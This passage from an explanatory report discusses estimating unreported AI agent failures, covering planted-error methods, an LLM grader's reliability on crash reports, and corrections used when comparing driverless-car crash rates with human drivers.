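The sessions must also be independent. Suppose 3,000 clean sessions come from 30 companies, and a certain failure happens either every time or never, depending on how a company has set up its agent. The 3,000 sessions then provide little more evidence than 30 would, and up to about 10% of companies could have the problem.

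### Planting known failures

A company can estimate what share of failures people or software notice by planting some itself. Suppose it plants 200 wrong totals in its agent's weekly reports and staff report 30 of them, so the estimated inclusion probability is 15%. If staff also reported 60 real errors of the same kind in that period, there were about 60 / 0.15 = 400 real errors in all. Chance variation in the planted sample alone gives a range of about 290 to 580.

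The calculation fails if the planted errors are easier or harder to spot than the real ones. People who know about the exercise may also check more carefully than usual. The exercise also can't cover kinds of failure that its designers haven't thought of.

Planting errors in a live product can also hurt people. A traveller given an invented booking might miss a flight, and a company that deceives its customers to test whether they notice errors could lose their trust. It is safer to use test accounts, or staff who have agreed in advance to occasional planted errors, and to correct each error before anyone acts on it. The company also has to label the planted errors, or they will end up in its own failure statistics.

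Published examples of planted or invented agent failures mostly test the software that looks for failures. In Wu's personal assistant, a planted violation exposed 67 empty checks, and MagicSchool invented 570 failures to test its graders. Neither example shows how often an ordinary user would notice a failure.

A test with crash reports shows how planted cases can give false reassurance. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge whether crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) were serious enough to report to the police. To check the model, Jang made controlled edits to 50 crash descriptions. When an edit added a relevant fact, such as an injury or the arrival of the police, the model raised its rating in 94–100% of cases. However, irrelevant edits also changed the rating 18% of the time. Renaming the company, for example, changed it in 14% of cases.

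In 512 real reports, a separate data field named a police agency. The model still classified 240 of those crashes as not reportable, almost always because the written description didn't mention the police. It recognised facts in the text well, but the companies that wrote the descriptions had often left them out. A grader that catches every planted error message in an agent's log could likewise miss most failures that produce no message.

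### Driverless cars and human drivers

Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have to correct for both missing reports and differences in miles driven. US regulators require companies to report even minor crashes of automated vehicles, while most data on human drivers come from the police. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reported crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 over an estimated 57 million miles, or 9.4 crashes per million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, human drivers in four cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024. Without a correction for missing reports, automated vehicles would therefore appear to crash more than twice as often as people.

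To compare self-driving cars with human drivers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) kept only the company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Its researchers read the crash descriptions for *Rise of the machines*, published in July 2026, and kept only 22% of 736 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the remaining crashes included 64 by Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, or 68% below the human rate. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for the other companies because their mileage wasn't available.

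Waymo instead adjusts the human crash rate upward, using the regulator's estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Through March 2026, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the adjusted human rate of 3.91. If Waymo made the adjustment by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate was about 2.66, and Waymo's was still 73% lower. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

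Some miles are also more dangerous than others. If human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, a fleet that drives 75% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a human rate of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles. Waymo adjusts its human benchmarks for location in this way, but lacks the data to do the same for time of day.

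The results still depend on what counts as a crash. In San Francisco, IIHS found a police-reportable crash rate only 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The studies also cover different periods. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's smaller gap may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable.

An apparently objective measure can mean different things for automated vehicles and human drivers. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car with only slight damage because it can't resume driving itself. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle,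 no reversing crashes remained. An agent test that counts every restart as a serious failure could overstate serious failures in the same way if the company restarts its agents routinely.

For companies that publish no mileage, Jang uses the number of times a car is hit from behind as a rough measure of exposure, since the driver behind usually causes such crashes. Automated vehicles hit the car in front 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind, compared with once for human drivers. IIHS's mileage data provide a check on this method. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit others from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were also hit from behind 40% less often. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives 0.15, which is close to Jang's figure but understates the improvement per mile, because how often a car is hit from behind depends on more than exposure.

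NASA runs a system that lets people in aviation voluntarily report safety problems, and it merges multiple reports of the same incident into one record. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA says these reports can't show how often incidents happen overall or provide a stable trend. The reports can still alert investigators to a hazard they didn't know about.

### What outsiders can do without a provider

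| Method | What outsiders can do now | What needs a provider's or operator's help |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Survey users about failures and whether they reported them | Match the answers to complaints and traces |
| Harm and exposure | Combine published usage figures, surveys and test results | Count the tasks attempted and how often each condition occurred |
| Overlap of two lists | Compare public databases, with a result that is probably too low | Compare complaints with a random audit, or activity logs with the final state of outside systems |
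| Weighted audit | Audit public coding sessions, with results that apply only to those sessions | Audit private traces, including those of business customers |
| Zero-failure limit | Apply it to a random sample of public sessions | Apply it to private use, with a measured detection rate |
| Planted failures | Test graders on edited public traces, or run a study with volunteers | Measure what staff and users notice in a live product |

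A provider could give some of the most useful help without publishing any conversations. For each kind of task, it could release the number of sessions, how many its reviewers read, how they chose them, how many of those had failed, and how many of the failures users had already reported. Outsiders could then calculate a failure rate with a margin of error and estimate the share of failures that users report. They would still have to trust the provider's reviewers unless an independent auditor could read a random part of the same sample.
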